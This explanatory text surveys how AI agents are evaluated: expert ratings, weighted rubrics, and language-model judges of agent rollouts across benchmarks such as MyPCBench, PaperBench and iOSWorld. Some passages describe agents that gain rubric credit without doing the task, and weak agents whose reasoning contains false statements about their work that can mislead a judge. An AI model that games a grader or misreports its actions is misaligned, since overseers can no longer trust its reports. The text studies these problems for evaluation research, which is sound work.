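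Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original GDPval study, with 47.6%. The news site AIgazine reports a later result of 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it released GPT-6 Astra. GDPval therefore offers less recent evidence than the Remote Labor Index.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, under a measure that gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues report no chance-corrected coefficient because they say the usual ones fit ordered scores less well, although a version of Krippendorff's alpha exists for such scores. If experts preferred the model's work 40% of the time, preferred the human's 50% of the time and declared a tie the other 10%, they would agree 51% of the time by chance. The 71% would then correspond to a corrected figure of about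 0.41, which is modest for people with years of experience in the same job.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes named itself and OpenAI's models used many dashes. Presentation also mattered. Claude's strength was layout and formatting, while GPT-5's was accuracy.

Such ratings are expensive. Assessing a piece of work for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At the first-time rate, that would cost about $170,000 per model, though experts who rank several pieces together presumably work faster. This gives evaluators a strong reason to use models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses them on GDPval tasks and reports that three judge models gave the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases,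 but these figures don't show whether the models agree with professionals.

Work that loses to a professional's can still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. Roughly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in another 23% the second expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were "catastrophic".

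GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its comparisons with professionals' work and lost about 61%. If 29% of the losses were unfit for use, about 18% of all its work was unusable. Its success rate would then be about 82% if success means producing usable work, compared with 39% if it means matching or beating a professional.

The choice matters for estimates of how much time agents save. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. With M for the model's time, R for checking, H for doing the task by hand and w for the success rate, the expected time is

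M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, M is about 4 minutes, R is 109 minutes and H is 404 minutes. At a success rate of 39%, the professional needs 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. At 82%, the professional needs about 186 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast, but roughly a third of the work they hand over is weaker than what a colleague would have produced.

### Whether taste is part of the task

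Some of the changes the METR maintainers rejected were clear false passes, because the code didn't fix the problem. Others were less clear, such as a change that fixes the reported bug with clumsy code. That change does the requested work, so calling it a failure means treating the project's standards as part of the task.

Experts have good reasons to reject work that functions but is poorly made. Maintainers have to read and change code for years, so clumsy code slows them down even if it works today. Human contributors face the same standards, and an agent can learn most of them from the surrounding files. In design work, taste is much of what the client is paying for. The Remote Labor Index fails web games that run but look amateurish because they are not what a client commissioned.

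The objection to relying on experts is that an agent can't satisfy a preference nobody has expressed. A maintainer who insists on one way of writing the code can be wrong in the same way as the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. The 68% baseline suggests this happens, since the projects had already accepted all of those changes. Standards also change, and Whitfill and colleagues expect that open-source projects may ask for different things as agents write and review more of the code.

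A reasonable rule is to hold the agent to any standard it could have found in the brief, the files or the profession's normal practice, but not to the reviewer's personal preferences. A reviewer working alone can't reliably tell the two apart, because a preference often feels like a standard to the person who holds it. Two reviewers working separately can do better, because a fault that both name is more likely to break a shared standard, while a fault that only one names may be a matter of taste or something the other missed. The METR study could have tested this on scikit-learn, which had two maintainers, but it gave them different changes to review.

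## Rubrics that split a task into separately graded criteria

Expert reviewers often apply standards that nobody has written down. A rubric puts those standards in writing before anyone grades the work. It replaces the question of whether the agent did the task with several smaller ones, such as whether it booked the right date and whether it stayed within the budget.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-E*, used simple rubrics for 25 phone tasks. One task, planning a day in Palo Alto, has many good answers. They wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a person checked the agent's screenshots and actions against it. The satisfaction score is the fraction of criteria met.

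Some of the criteria described what a user would want, such as "Viewed multiple attractions". Others were milestones, such as "Opened Tripadvisor". Opening Tripadvisor doesn't necessarily help the user, and an agent that plans an equally good day with another app loses the point. Agents also earn partial credit in runs they don't finish. AppAgent had a satisfaction score of 25.2%, although 96% of its runs broke off for reasons such as running out of steps or repeating the same action.

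### Writing criteria that a grader can check

Each criterion should make a single claim. "The agent booked a table for Friday and told the guests" makes two, so a grader has no correct verdict if the agent booked the table but didn't tell the guests. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, attributes the agreement between its judge models to criteria that make one claim each and make sense on their own. When one model graded the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 criteria.

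Criteria also shouldn't overlap. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which uses rubric scores to train agents, points out that overlapping criteria count one mistake twice. An agent that fails one of five criteria because it got a date wrong scores 80%. If the rubric's writer adds a sixth criterion that asks about the same date, the score for the same work falls to 67%. The judge in *DRACO* can also mark a criterion as not applicable, which drops it from that run's score.

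Finally, the record has to show whether the agent met the criterion. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as personal assistants on the simulated computer of one fictional user, with email, banking and 15 other web applications. A coding agent drafted a rubric for each of the 184 tasks. At least two of the researchers then reviewed every task, ran it from start to finish and confirmed that a grader could check each criterion from a screenshot. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, requires more detail from the task's writer, who must name what to inspect for every criterion, the expected result and the evidence that would prove it.

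The grader can check all the criteria at once or one at a time. MyPCBench checks them one at a time, following *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in which a model judge receives the whole record, a single criterion, and an instruction to ignore every other requirement.

### Weighted scores and perfect runs

Most MyPCBench rubrics give more weight to some criteria than to others. Let w be the weight of a criterion, with the weights for each task adding up to 1, and let v be the verdict, 1 for met and 0 for not met. The score for task i is the sum over its criteria,

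sᵢ = Σ w × v

and for a benchmark of T tasks,

rubric score = (1/T) × Σ sᵢ

perfect rate = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / T

The rubric score gives partial credit, while the perfect rate counts only tasks on which the agent met every criterion. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the agent's average rubric score on the tasks it did not complete perfectly.

| Model | Rubric score | Perfect rate | Average score on imperfect tasks |
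|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5% | 7.6% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% | 4% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the gap between the two measures is still instructive. The larger Qwen model's rubric score is nearly 80% of GPT-5.5's, but it completes only about a quarter as many tasks. The two models earn about the same partial credit on the tasks they don't complete, so the rubric score hides most of the difference a user would notice.

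The perfect rate has the opposite weakness, because one grading mistake can make a flawless run count as a failure. MyPCBench has 6.5 criteria per task on average. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18% of flawless runs.

Longer rubrics make this worse. *Continual Learning Exam* has about 27 criteria per assignment and passes only work that meets them all. A 1% error rate on each criterion would reject 24% of flawless submissions. The assignments come in sequences of five, and an agent that fails one can't attempt the rest. With one submission per assignment, a flawless agent would get credit for only about 48% of the assignments on average. The benchmark also has a setting that allows a second submission, which would raise this to about 84%.

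### How an agent can score 0.85 without doing the task

One MyPCBench task asks the agent to send Pam $100 through Zelle, a bank transfer service. The agent has to check the chat app first to make sure she is a contact, and add a memo to the transfer. Suppose a rubric for this task had the weights below, and the agent filled in the payment form correctly but never pressed the send button.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
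|---|---|---|
| Found Pam among the chat app's contacts | 0.20 | Yes |
| Chose Pam as the recipient | 0.20 | Yes |
| Entered $100 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Wrote a memo | 0.15 | Yes |
| Made no other payment | 0.10 | Yes |
| Sent the transfer | 0.15 | No |

The agent scores 0.85, and Pam has no money. An agent that did nothing at all would score 0.10 for making no other payment.

The perfect rate would count this run as a failure, but it would do the same to a run that sent the money and left out the memo. Raising the transfer's weight to 0.60 and reducing the other weights in proportion would help only partly, because the agent would still score 0.40.

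*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks, lets the writer mark some criteria as critical. *CAP* (2026), a test of agents that work across several websites, gives the rule as a formula:

- If the agent fails any critical criterion, the score is 0.
- If it meets all of them, the score is the average of the non-critical criteria.
- If it meets all of them and there are no others, the score is 1.

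If the transfer is marked as critical, an agent that doesn't send the payment scores 0. But critical criteria don't count towards the average, so an agent that meets every critical criterion but no others gets the same 0 as one that did nothing. The rule also works only if the rubric's writer has recognised which criteria are critical.

### PaperBench and its 8,316 criteria

Large projects need too many criteria for a flat list. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree, and its top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level has a branch for each contribution, and the branches keep dividing until an expert could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes.

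The grader gives a pass or a fail only to the requirements at the ends of the branches. Each requirement above them gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the replication score. A requirement with a quarter of the weight in a branch that counts for half the total contributes 12.5% of the score. The weights reflect how important each requirement is, not how hard it is to meet.

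Starace and colleagues used three types of criterion: whether the code looked correct, whether it ran, and whether the results matched those of the paper being replicated. Matching results would be enough to show a replication, but grading only the results would give no credit to an agent that did most of the work without matching them.

The mix of criterion types affects the score considerably. An agent using OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full rubrics and 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks correct. Across papers, o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full one.

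Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of the project. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it. Each rubric took several weeks and dozens of hours of work. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write equally good rubrics, and the models of the time couldn't write reliable ones alone.

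A person needs tens of hours to grade one attempt against such a rubric, so Starace and colleagues used a model judge. They tested candidate models on human-graded attempts at five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best value, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83 at about $66 per attempt. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per attempt. Random guessing scored 0.49.

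An F1 score of 0.83 leaves many wrong verdicts among hundreds of criteria, and the error rate probably differs between good and bad attempts. If the judge wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria in every attempt, no agent could score much below 17%, but the weakest agent scored 2.6%. That score is low partly because an attempt automatically fails every criterion about running code and matching results if it has no script to run the experiments. Still, the judge must wrongly pass a much smaller share of unmet criteria in poor attempts than its average accuracy suggests.

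### Removing the rubric piece by piece

The choice of judge can matter little. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered all the questions and then graded every answer sheet three times. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers as reference points. The judges always gave the blank sheet zero and gave the official answers 99% of the marks on average.

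Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same scores.

To find out why, Lin took 12 of the questions and removed parts of the rubric. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable. With the full rubric, reliability was 0.880. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, it was 0.888, no measurable change. When Lin removed the official answer too, it fell to 0.628, and the judges gave higher scores.

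Without the official answer, the judges had to solve each question themselves. They still separated strong answers from weak ones on a mathematics question and a civics question they could work out. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the difference they found between strong and weak answers shrank by about two-thirds.

The judges graded exam answers, not rollouts. To grade a rollout, a judge first has to find the relevant moment among dozens of screenshots, and the judge's ability may matter more for that. Lin also had no human examiners, so the results show that the judges were consistent but not that a teacher would agree with them. Only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the answers, so the finding that detailed criteria add nothing rests on very little evidence.

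### Tasks with no official answer

Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer. The judges gave all six models' essays nearly the same mark, regardless of how much guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart, so the experiment can't show whether detailed criteria help when there is no official answer.

For many agent tasks, somebody can work out the answer in advance and write it into the criteria. If a criterion says "The total on the invoice is $4,310" instead of "The total on the invoice is correct", the judge only has to read a number, not do the sum. *Continual Learning Exam* takes this approach, and its evaluator compares the work with human-verified reference materials instead of solving the task again. Including the answer probably preserves most of the benefit that Lin found in official answers,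 though nobody has repeated the removal experiment on rollouts.

Some tasks, such as building a beautiful waterfall in Minecraft or planning a good day in Palo Alto, have no official answer. A rubric can include criteria such as whether the water flows or whether the plan leaves time for lunch, but these cover only part of what people want. The Remote Labor Index abandoned detailed rubrics for this reason.

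Poor criteria can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

A judge may also pay little attention to a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria while keeping the answers the same. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge tested did so for only 16.8% of answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but this is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. Evaluators can test their own rubrics the same way by reversing a few criteria and grading again.

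### Two rubrics for the same task

Even good criteria are partly a matter of choice. Starace and colleagues say that other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". A rubric therefore moves much of the subjectivity in an evaluation from the grader to the rubric's writer, where repeated grading can't detect it.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, an AI agent explored the project's code as it stood before the fix and wrote about ten yes/no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. A model judge then read each submitted change without running it and marked each criterion. The judge didn't see the weights, so they couldn't influence its verdicts.

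On 100 of the tasks, Gerek and colleagues compared how much scores varied between repeated gradings and between rubrics. When the judge graded the same change five times with one rubric, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.020. Across three rubrics that the agent wrote independently, it was 0.081, about four times as large. The ranking of changes within a task was also much less stable across rubrics, with a Kendall's rank correlation of about 0.74, compared with 0.96 between repeated gradings.

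This suggests spending money on extra rubrics before extra gradings. A rubric cost about $0.25 and a grading half a cent. Averaging over four rubrics should halve the variation in scores that comes from the choice of rubric, for about a dollar per task. The same model wrote all four, so averaging won't remove the effects of that model's habits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other and differ considerably from those of other models, so rubrics from several models may work better.

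The projects' own fixes served as anchor cases, and their average score was only 0.814. Just 11.8% met every criterion, so a perfect rate based on these rubrics would count the other 88% as failures, even though the projects had accepted them. Some of these fixes may have had real faults, and the judge made mistakes. But the fixes scored lowest on criteria about which parts of the code to change, which suggests that some rubrics required one particular solution when others would also have worked.

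Individual cases show errors by both the writer and the judge:

- One change broke a file so badly that Python could not load it. It scored 0.943.
- Four submissions made the same one-line change to a setting. Three scored 0.76 and the other 0.24.
- A change that passed the project's tests scored 0.083. The rubric had correctly identified a feature that the change broke and the tests didn't cover, but most of the lost points came from other criteria, some of them mistaken.

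A score of 0.8 is an estimate of how much of one sampled list of requirements the change meets. Gerek and colleagues therefore warn against reading it as an 80% chance of passing the tests, or as meaning that the task is 80% complete.

The scores are more useful for ranking. When one change passed a task's tests and another failed them, the passing change scored higher about 83% of the time. Gerek and colleagues also ranked 15 coding systems using only the rubric scores of their failed changes, and the order was almost the same as ranking by pass rate (Spearman correlation of 0.97). All this evidence comes from Python projects, and mostly from small fixes.

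### Where the criteria come from

Rubric writers can reduce the influence of any one person's choices by drawing on many examples of professional work. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 3,079 Chinese financial research reports to build rubrics for agents that search the web and write such reports. They sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. For each type, models identified the questions analysts repeatedly asked and turned them into yes/no criteria, 8,160 in all.

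A single expert report typically covered only about half of the questions for its type. To test a rubric based on one report, Wang and colleagues rescored ten agents using only the questions that each task's own source report covered. The average score rose by 10.5 points, and 9 of the 45 pairs of agents switched order, giving a Kendall correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. Using fewer questions explains part of the change in ranking, since random sets of the same size gave a correlation of 0.81. With questions from ten reports, the correlation was 0.95.

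Changing the judge had less effect on the order. A second model scored the reports 8.0 points lower on average, but only 3 of the 45 pairs changed order between the two rankings (a correlation of 0.87). Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, although each judge's ranking may still be useful.

The two judges agreed on 85.4% of individual criteria (kappa 0.71). They agreed much less when they applied ten general rules about flaws in arguments, such as unsupported claims, to the same reports (median kappa 0.16). Each criterion stated what the report had to contain, while the general rules left the judges to decide how serious a flaw had to be to count. The two grading setups also differed in other ways, including how much reasoning one of the judges did, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

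Specific criteria can still miss factual errors, because they test whether a report includes an analysis, not whether its facts are right. Agreement between the two model judges also overstates how well they agree with a person. When one of the researchers marked 300 criteria without seeing the models' verdicts, the kappa with the two judges was 0.49 and 0.43. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many of the cases on which the judges disagreed.

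RubricAtlas also has negative criteria, which catch a plausible substitute for the required work. For example, a report may compare a company with the industry average instead of the named competitors the rubric asks for. If a judge finds the substitute, that part of the report scores zero, whatever else it contains.

The judges agreed on 99.0% of these criteria, but kappa was only 0.39. One judge reported a substitute 262 times in 25,164 verdicts and the other 151 times, so they would have agreed on about 98.4% by chance. Judging from the published figures, they reported the same substitute only about 80 times. So in most cases where either judge gave part of a report zero for this reason, the other did not. A person could settle these cases by reading the roughly 330 passages that at least one judge flagged, little more than 1% of the total, but this would not find substitutes that both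 judges missed.

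## Language models as judges of rollouts

A language model can judge whether a whole rollout succeeded, as well as whether it met individual criteria. This doesn't require a checker written for the task, and the model can grade thousands of rollouts that nobody has time to watch.

Model judges became popular in 2023 for comparing chatbots' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Early judges of agents, often called success detectors, received little evidence. DigiRL, a 2024 method for training phone agents, gave a model the instruction and the last screenshot and used its verdict as the reward. WebRL, a similar method for web agents, also gave the model a list of the agent's actions.

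AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of web agents. Experts labeled 1,302 rollouts, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 judges, built from three designs and four models. Their main measure was precision, because a developer who trains an agent on the rollouts a judge passes needs those rollouts to be actual successes. They measured agreement between experts on only one subset, where it was 89.3%.

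### What the judge sees and returns

Jang, Woodside and colleagues test agents on a simulated iPhone that holds the messages, payments and bookings of one fictional user. The judge in Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and it receives:

- the instruction
- a screenshot from before each step, with the action the agent then took
- a screenshot of the final state
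- the agent's final answer
- a rubric for the task

The judge returns true or false for the whole task and for each criterion, and gives its reasons. The prompt allows the judge to pass the task only if the agent fully achieved the goal, and to pass a criterion only on clear evidence.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests agents that call software tools while talking to a simulated user who sends them images. Its judge reads the conversation and every tool call with its result, then decides whether the agent completed the task, followed the instructions, used the tools validly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information. A rollout passes only if it meets all five criteria.

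Some judges also have information that the agent had to find out. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives phone agents incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent has to work out the restaurant from the user's history and ask the user what time to book. The judge receives both answers in advance, so it only has to compare them with the booking.

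### The final state, each step or the whole rollout

A judge that sees only the final state misses what happened earlier. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several judge designs on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and judge. The judge matched human verdicts on 73.8% of rollouts when it saw only the last screenshot. Adding the list of actions raised this to 79.8%, and adding screenshots from the last 15 steps raised it to 84.7%.

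More screenshots don't always make a judge more accurate, because it can process only a limited amount of input. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at roughly constant cost. The judge was 91.2% accurate with 16 larger screenshots per rollout and 86.6% accurate with up to 192 tiny ones.

Another design judges each step separately. Jang and colleagues tested a version in which the judge sees one screenshot at a time, with the agent's action and reasoning, and lists the criteria now met. A criterion counts as met if the judge lists it at any step. They compared this with their whole-rollout judge on 128 rollouts and 1,094 criteria that people had also marked. The last column uses their figure that 67% of the criteria were met.

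| Judge | Task verdicts matching people | Kappa | Criteria matching people | Kappa | Unmet criteria wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout | 89% | 0.77 | 86% | 0.69 | 79 of about 360 |
| One step at a time | 80% | 0.61 | 81% | 0.51 | 188 of about 360 |

The per-step judge wrongly passed about half of the unmet criteria. This follows from the rule for combining the steps, which passes a criterion if the judge lists it as met on any screenshot, so each screenshot is another chance for a mistake. If the judge wrongly lists an unmet criterion on 2% of screenshots, and its mistakes are independent, it will do so at least once in a 34-step rollout about half the time. The rule also never removes credit, so an agent that sets an alarm and then deletes it keeps the point.

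The whole-rollout judge agreed with people 86% of the time, but it wrongly passed about a fifth of the unmet criteria. Those errors had little effect on the agreement rate because most criteria were met. The judge disagreed with people about 15% of the time on criteria about the content of a report or an answer, but never on whether the agent had tapped or selected something.

### How often judges match people

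The largest of the 2026 validations is MobileJudgeBench, the collection of 931 phone rollouts in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Its developers combined six judging methods with five models and compared the resulting 30 judges' verdicts with the human labels. The best judge used a simple method the developers had designed, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Its input was the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. The worst used GPT-5-mini, and its input included only the last screenshot and a list of the elements on that screen.

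| Validation | Judge model | Rollouts | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileJudgeBench, best judge | Gemini 3 Flash | 931 | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| MobileJudgeBench, worst judge | GPT-5-mini | 931 | 76.4% | 0.54 |
| *iOSWorld* | GPT-5.4 Mini | 128 | 89% | 0.77 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 86% | 0.71 |
| *iPrefBench* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 97.0% | 0.94 |

The two kappas for MobileJudgeBench are calculated from its published precision and recall.

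The *iPrefBench* judge did best, but it was also the newest model and had the answers. It agreed with people on 97.0% of 100 rollouts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 91% to 99%. Its agreement on individual criteria was lower, at 95.7%. We would expect it to be higher, because each task has about five criteria and one wrong criterion can change the result. Presumably, the judge's mistakes fell mostly on rollouts that had also failed for another reason.

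A judge validated on one agent may do worse on another. All 128 rollouts in the main *iOSWorld* validation came from Claude Opus 4.6. When Jang and colleagues had people label 32 rollouts by Gemini 3 Flash and 32 by GPT-5.4 Mini, the judge agreed with the human labels only 75% and 81% of the time, respectively. These samples are small, and Jang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to less careful labelling.

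Judges with modest accuracy can still rank agents well if the agents differ enough. In MobileJudgeBench, human labels gave success rates from 14% to 89% across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The best judge's ranking of these combinations had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, and its estimates of the success rates were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. It would probably do worse at ranking agents that are only a few points apart.

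Across the 30 judges, precision didn't predict how well a judge ranked agents. The judge with the highest precision, 92.3%, passed only 63.8% of the real successes, so the success rates it estimated for agents were off by 15.9 points on average.

### Why human disagreement limits the score

A judge's agreement score depends on the labels as well as the judge. Pairs of MobileJudgeBench annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. If they all made mistakes at the same rate and independently, each was right about 94% of the time, because two such people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

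0.938² + 0.062² ≈ 0.884

A perfect judge would therefore match one annotator's labels on only about 94% of rollouts, and a judge that was right 90% of the time would match them on about 85%. The annotators discussed their disagreements before settling the final labels, which should have removed many mistakes. So the best judge could score 90.9%, higher than the agreement between annotators, without being more accurate than a person.

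Mistakes that the annotators and the judge share make the judge look more accurate than it is. Both look at the same screenshots, so if those are misleading, both may give the same wrong verdict, and the judge's is then counted as correct.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled the same 100 rollouts, with an average kappa of 0.78 between pairs. Ma and colleagues measured the judge against the majority vote of the three and got a kappa of 0.71. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because the majority vote is more reliable than any one expert. By the same reasoning as above, a fourth expert of equal ability would match the majority about 93% of the time. The judge matched it 86% of the time, so it made about twice as many errors as that expert would.

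No such comparison is possible for *iOSWorld*, because four people divided the 128 rollouts among themselves, apparently with one person per rollout. The judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Some of that range is due to chance, since each person labelled only 26 to 47 rollouts, but some may come from differences between the people.

### Lenient judges and strict ones

Model judges are often considered lenient, and some are. On MobileJudgeBench, one method running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL passed about 40% of the failed rollouts. Of the 78 rollouts that at least four of five existing methods got wrong with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 were false passes. In many of these, the judge had accepted partly finished work or ignored a condition in the instruction, such as that a car park be the nearest one.

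GPT-5-mini erred in the opposite direction, and 30 of its 48 hard cases were false fails. In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 was a worse judge than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini because it was too strict. It failed 27 rollouts that people had passed and passed only one that they had failed.

A model can be a lenient or strict judge depending on the method. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.1% of the successes in MobileJudgeBench when it used the simple method, but 61.9% when it was given only the final state. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's errors with the exact model, prompt and inputs they plan to use.

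Strictness can distort a benchmark's main result as much as leniency. The *MM-ToolSandBox* judge passed only two of the 56 rollouts that most experts had failed, but it also failed 12 of the 44 that most had passed. Ma and colleagues treat its scores as a lower bound and report that no agent reaches 50%, with Claude Opus 4.5 the best at 48.8%. The formula for an imperfect checker gives an estimate of the true rate:

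s = (o − f) / (1 − m − f) = (0.488 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.273 − 0.036) ≈ 0.65

Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have done about 65% of the tasks. This assumes that the judge's error rates for that agent match those in the validation sample, and 44 successful rollouts are too few for a precise estimate. But the finding that the best agent fails most of its tasks could easily be a result of the judge's errors.

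### The agent's own account

Agents often explain their actions as they work, and a judge that reads the explanations may accept false ones. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also saw the agent's text and actions. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the extra information raised the judge's accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7%. When it was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.3%. They attribute the drop to false statements in that agent's reasoning.

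The differences are about five rollouts in 361, so they could be chance. But the same pattern appeared on a set of phone tasks, where accuracy rose slightly for the strong agent and fell slightly for the weak one. On MobileJudgeBench, adding the agents' reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged. The evidence doesn't support hiding the agent's text from every judge, but it is a reason to be careful with weak agents.

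Cui and colleagues first have a model summarise what the agent saw and did at each step, leaving out its plans and analysis. Removing this step lowered their judge's accuracy, measured against the benchmark's scripts, by 2.2 points for the weak agent and 0.3 for the strong one.

### Evidence that isn't in the screenshots

Judges sometimes fail a successful run because they overlook evidence they have. In 12 of GPT-5-mini's 48 hard cases, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. In seven others, the agent had changed something that no screenshot showed. Longer records can help with the first problem but not the second.

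Cui and colleagues address both with VAGEN, a judge that can inspect the machine after the agent has finished. It works in up to three stages:

1. The judge reads the instruction, the summary of the agent's actions and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if the evidence is clear.
2. If it isn't clear, the judge asks for screenshots from particular steps.
3. If those don't settle the matter, the judge examines the machine by running commands or opening applications. To check whether the agent bought a book, for example, it can open the shop's order page.

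VAGEN matched human verdicts on 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rollouts, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that read only the record. Most of the advantage depends on the third stage. When Cui and colleagues removed it, agreement with the benchmark's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

This judge takes an average of 17.4 steps per rollout, about 60% of the agent's 28.5. It needs the machine in the state the agent left it, so it can't work from old recordings. It might also change the evidence by clicking on the wrong thing, so Cui and colleagues recommend running it with limited permissions.

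### Whether judges favour their own model family

Research on chatbots has found that models tend to prefer their own answers. A developer who uses one company's model to judge agents from several companies might therefore give that company's agents an advantage.

Jang and colleagues checked whether their judge was inflating the scores of two of their agents, because the judge and both agents came from OpenAI. They had Gemini 3 Flash re-judge about 510 rollouts by those agents. If the OpenAI judge had been inflating the scores, Gemini's pass rate should have been lower. It was higher in all four groups of rollouts, by 3.0 points on average.

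Gemini was the stricter of the two judges on the 128 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.6, passing 35.2% against the OpenAI judge's 39.1%, so the earlier gap doesn't just show that Gemini is more lenient. Compared with Gemini, the OpenAI judge was harder on OpenAI's agents and easier on Anthropic's, the opposite of favouritism. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't favour itself either. It passed 30.5% of its own rollouts, fewer than any of the other five judges except GPT-5.4.

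Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their Claude judge. They re-scored every rollout with Gemini 3.0 Flash and an open Qwen model, and the new rankings had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the original. They mention that their benchmark could also favour Claude because they used Claude Opus 4.5 to check whether tasks were solvable. Tasks that only other models could solve may have been more likely to be dropped.

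These checks cover only a few models and would miss a small bias. Still, favouritism may well matter less for rollouts than for chat, because judging whether a restaurant booking exists depends less on style than judging which of two answers reads better does.

### When the judge and the checker disagree

Developers often test a new judge against a benchmark's own checkers, because that needs no human labels. Every mistake by a checker then counts against the judge. Cui and colleagues noticed that VAGEN seemed to pass many failed rollouts on OSWorld-Verified, and they had people check whether VAGEN or the benchmark's checkers were right.

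Researchers first read all of the roughly 200 Claude Sonnet 4.5 rollouts that the scripts had passed, and found no false passes. Two researchers then separately read the roughly 160 that the scripts had failed. One judged that 37 had succeeded and the other 35, with 34 in common. Where they disagreed, the script's verdict stood.

So about 21% of the recorded failures were false fails, and the agent's success rate was about 65%, not 55.9%. The causes were ones that affect any state checker:

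- The agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with a command instead of through the menus, and the script rejected it.
- A task asked the agent to find a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names.
- A task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only in column C.

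The last case is debatable, because most people would expect the new column next to the old ones.

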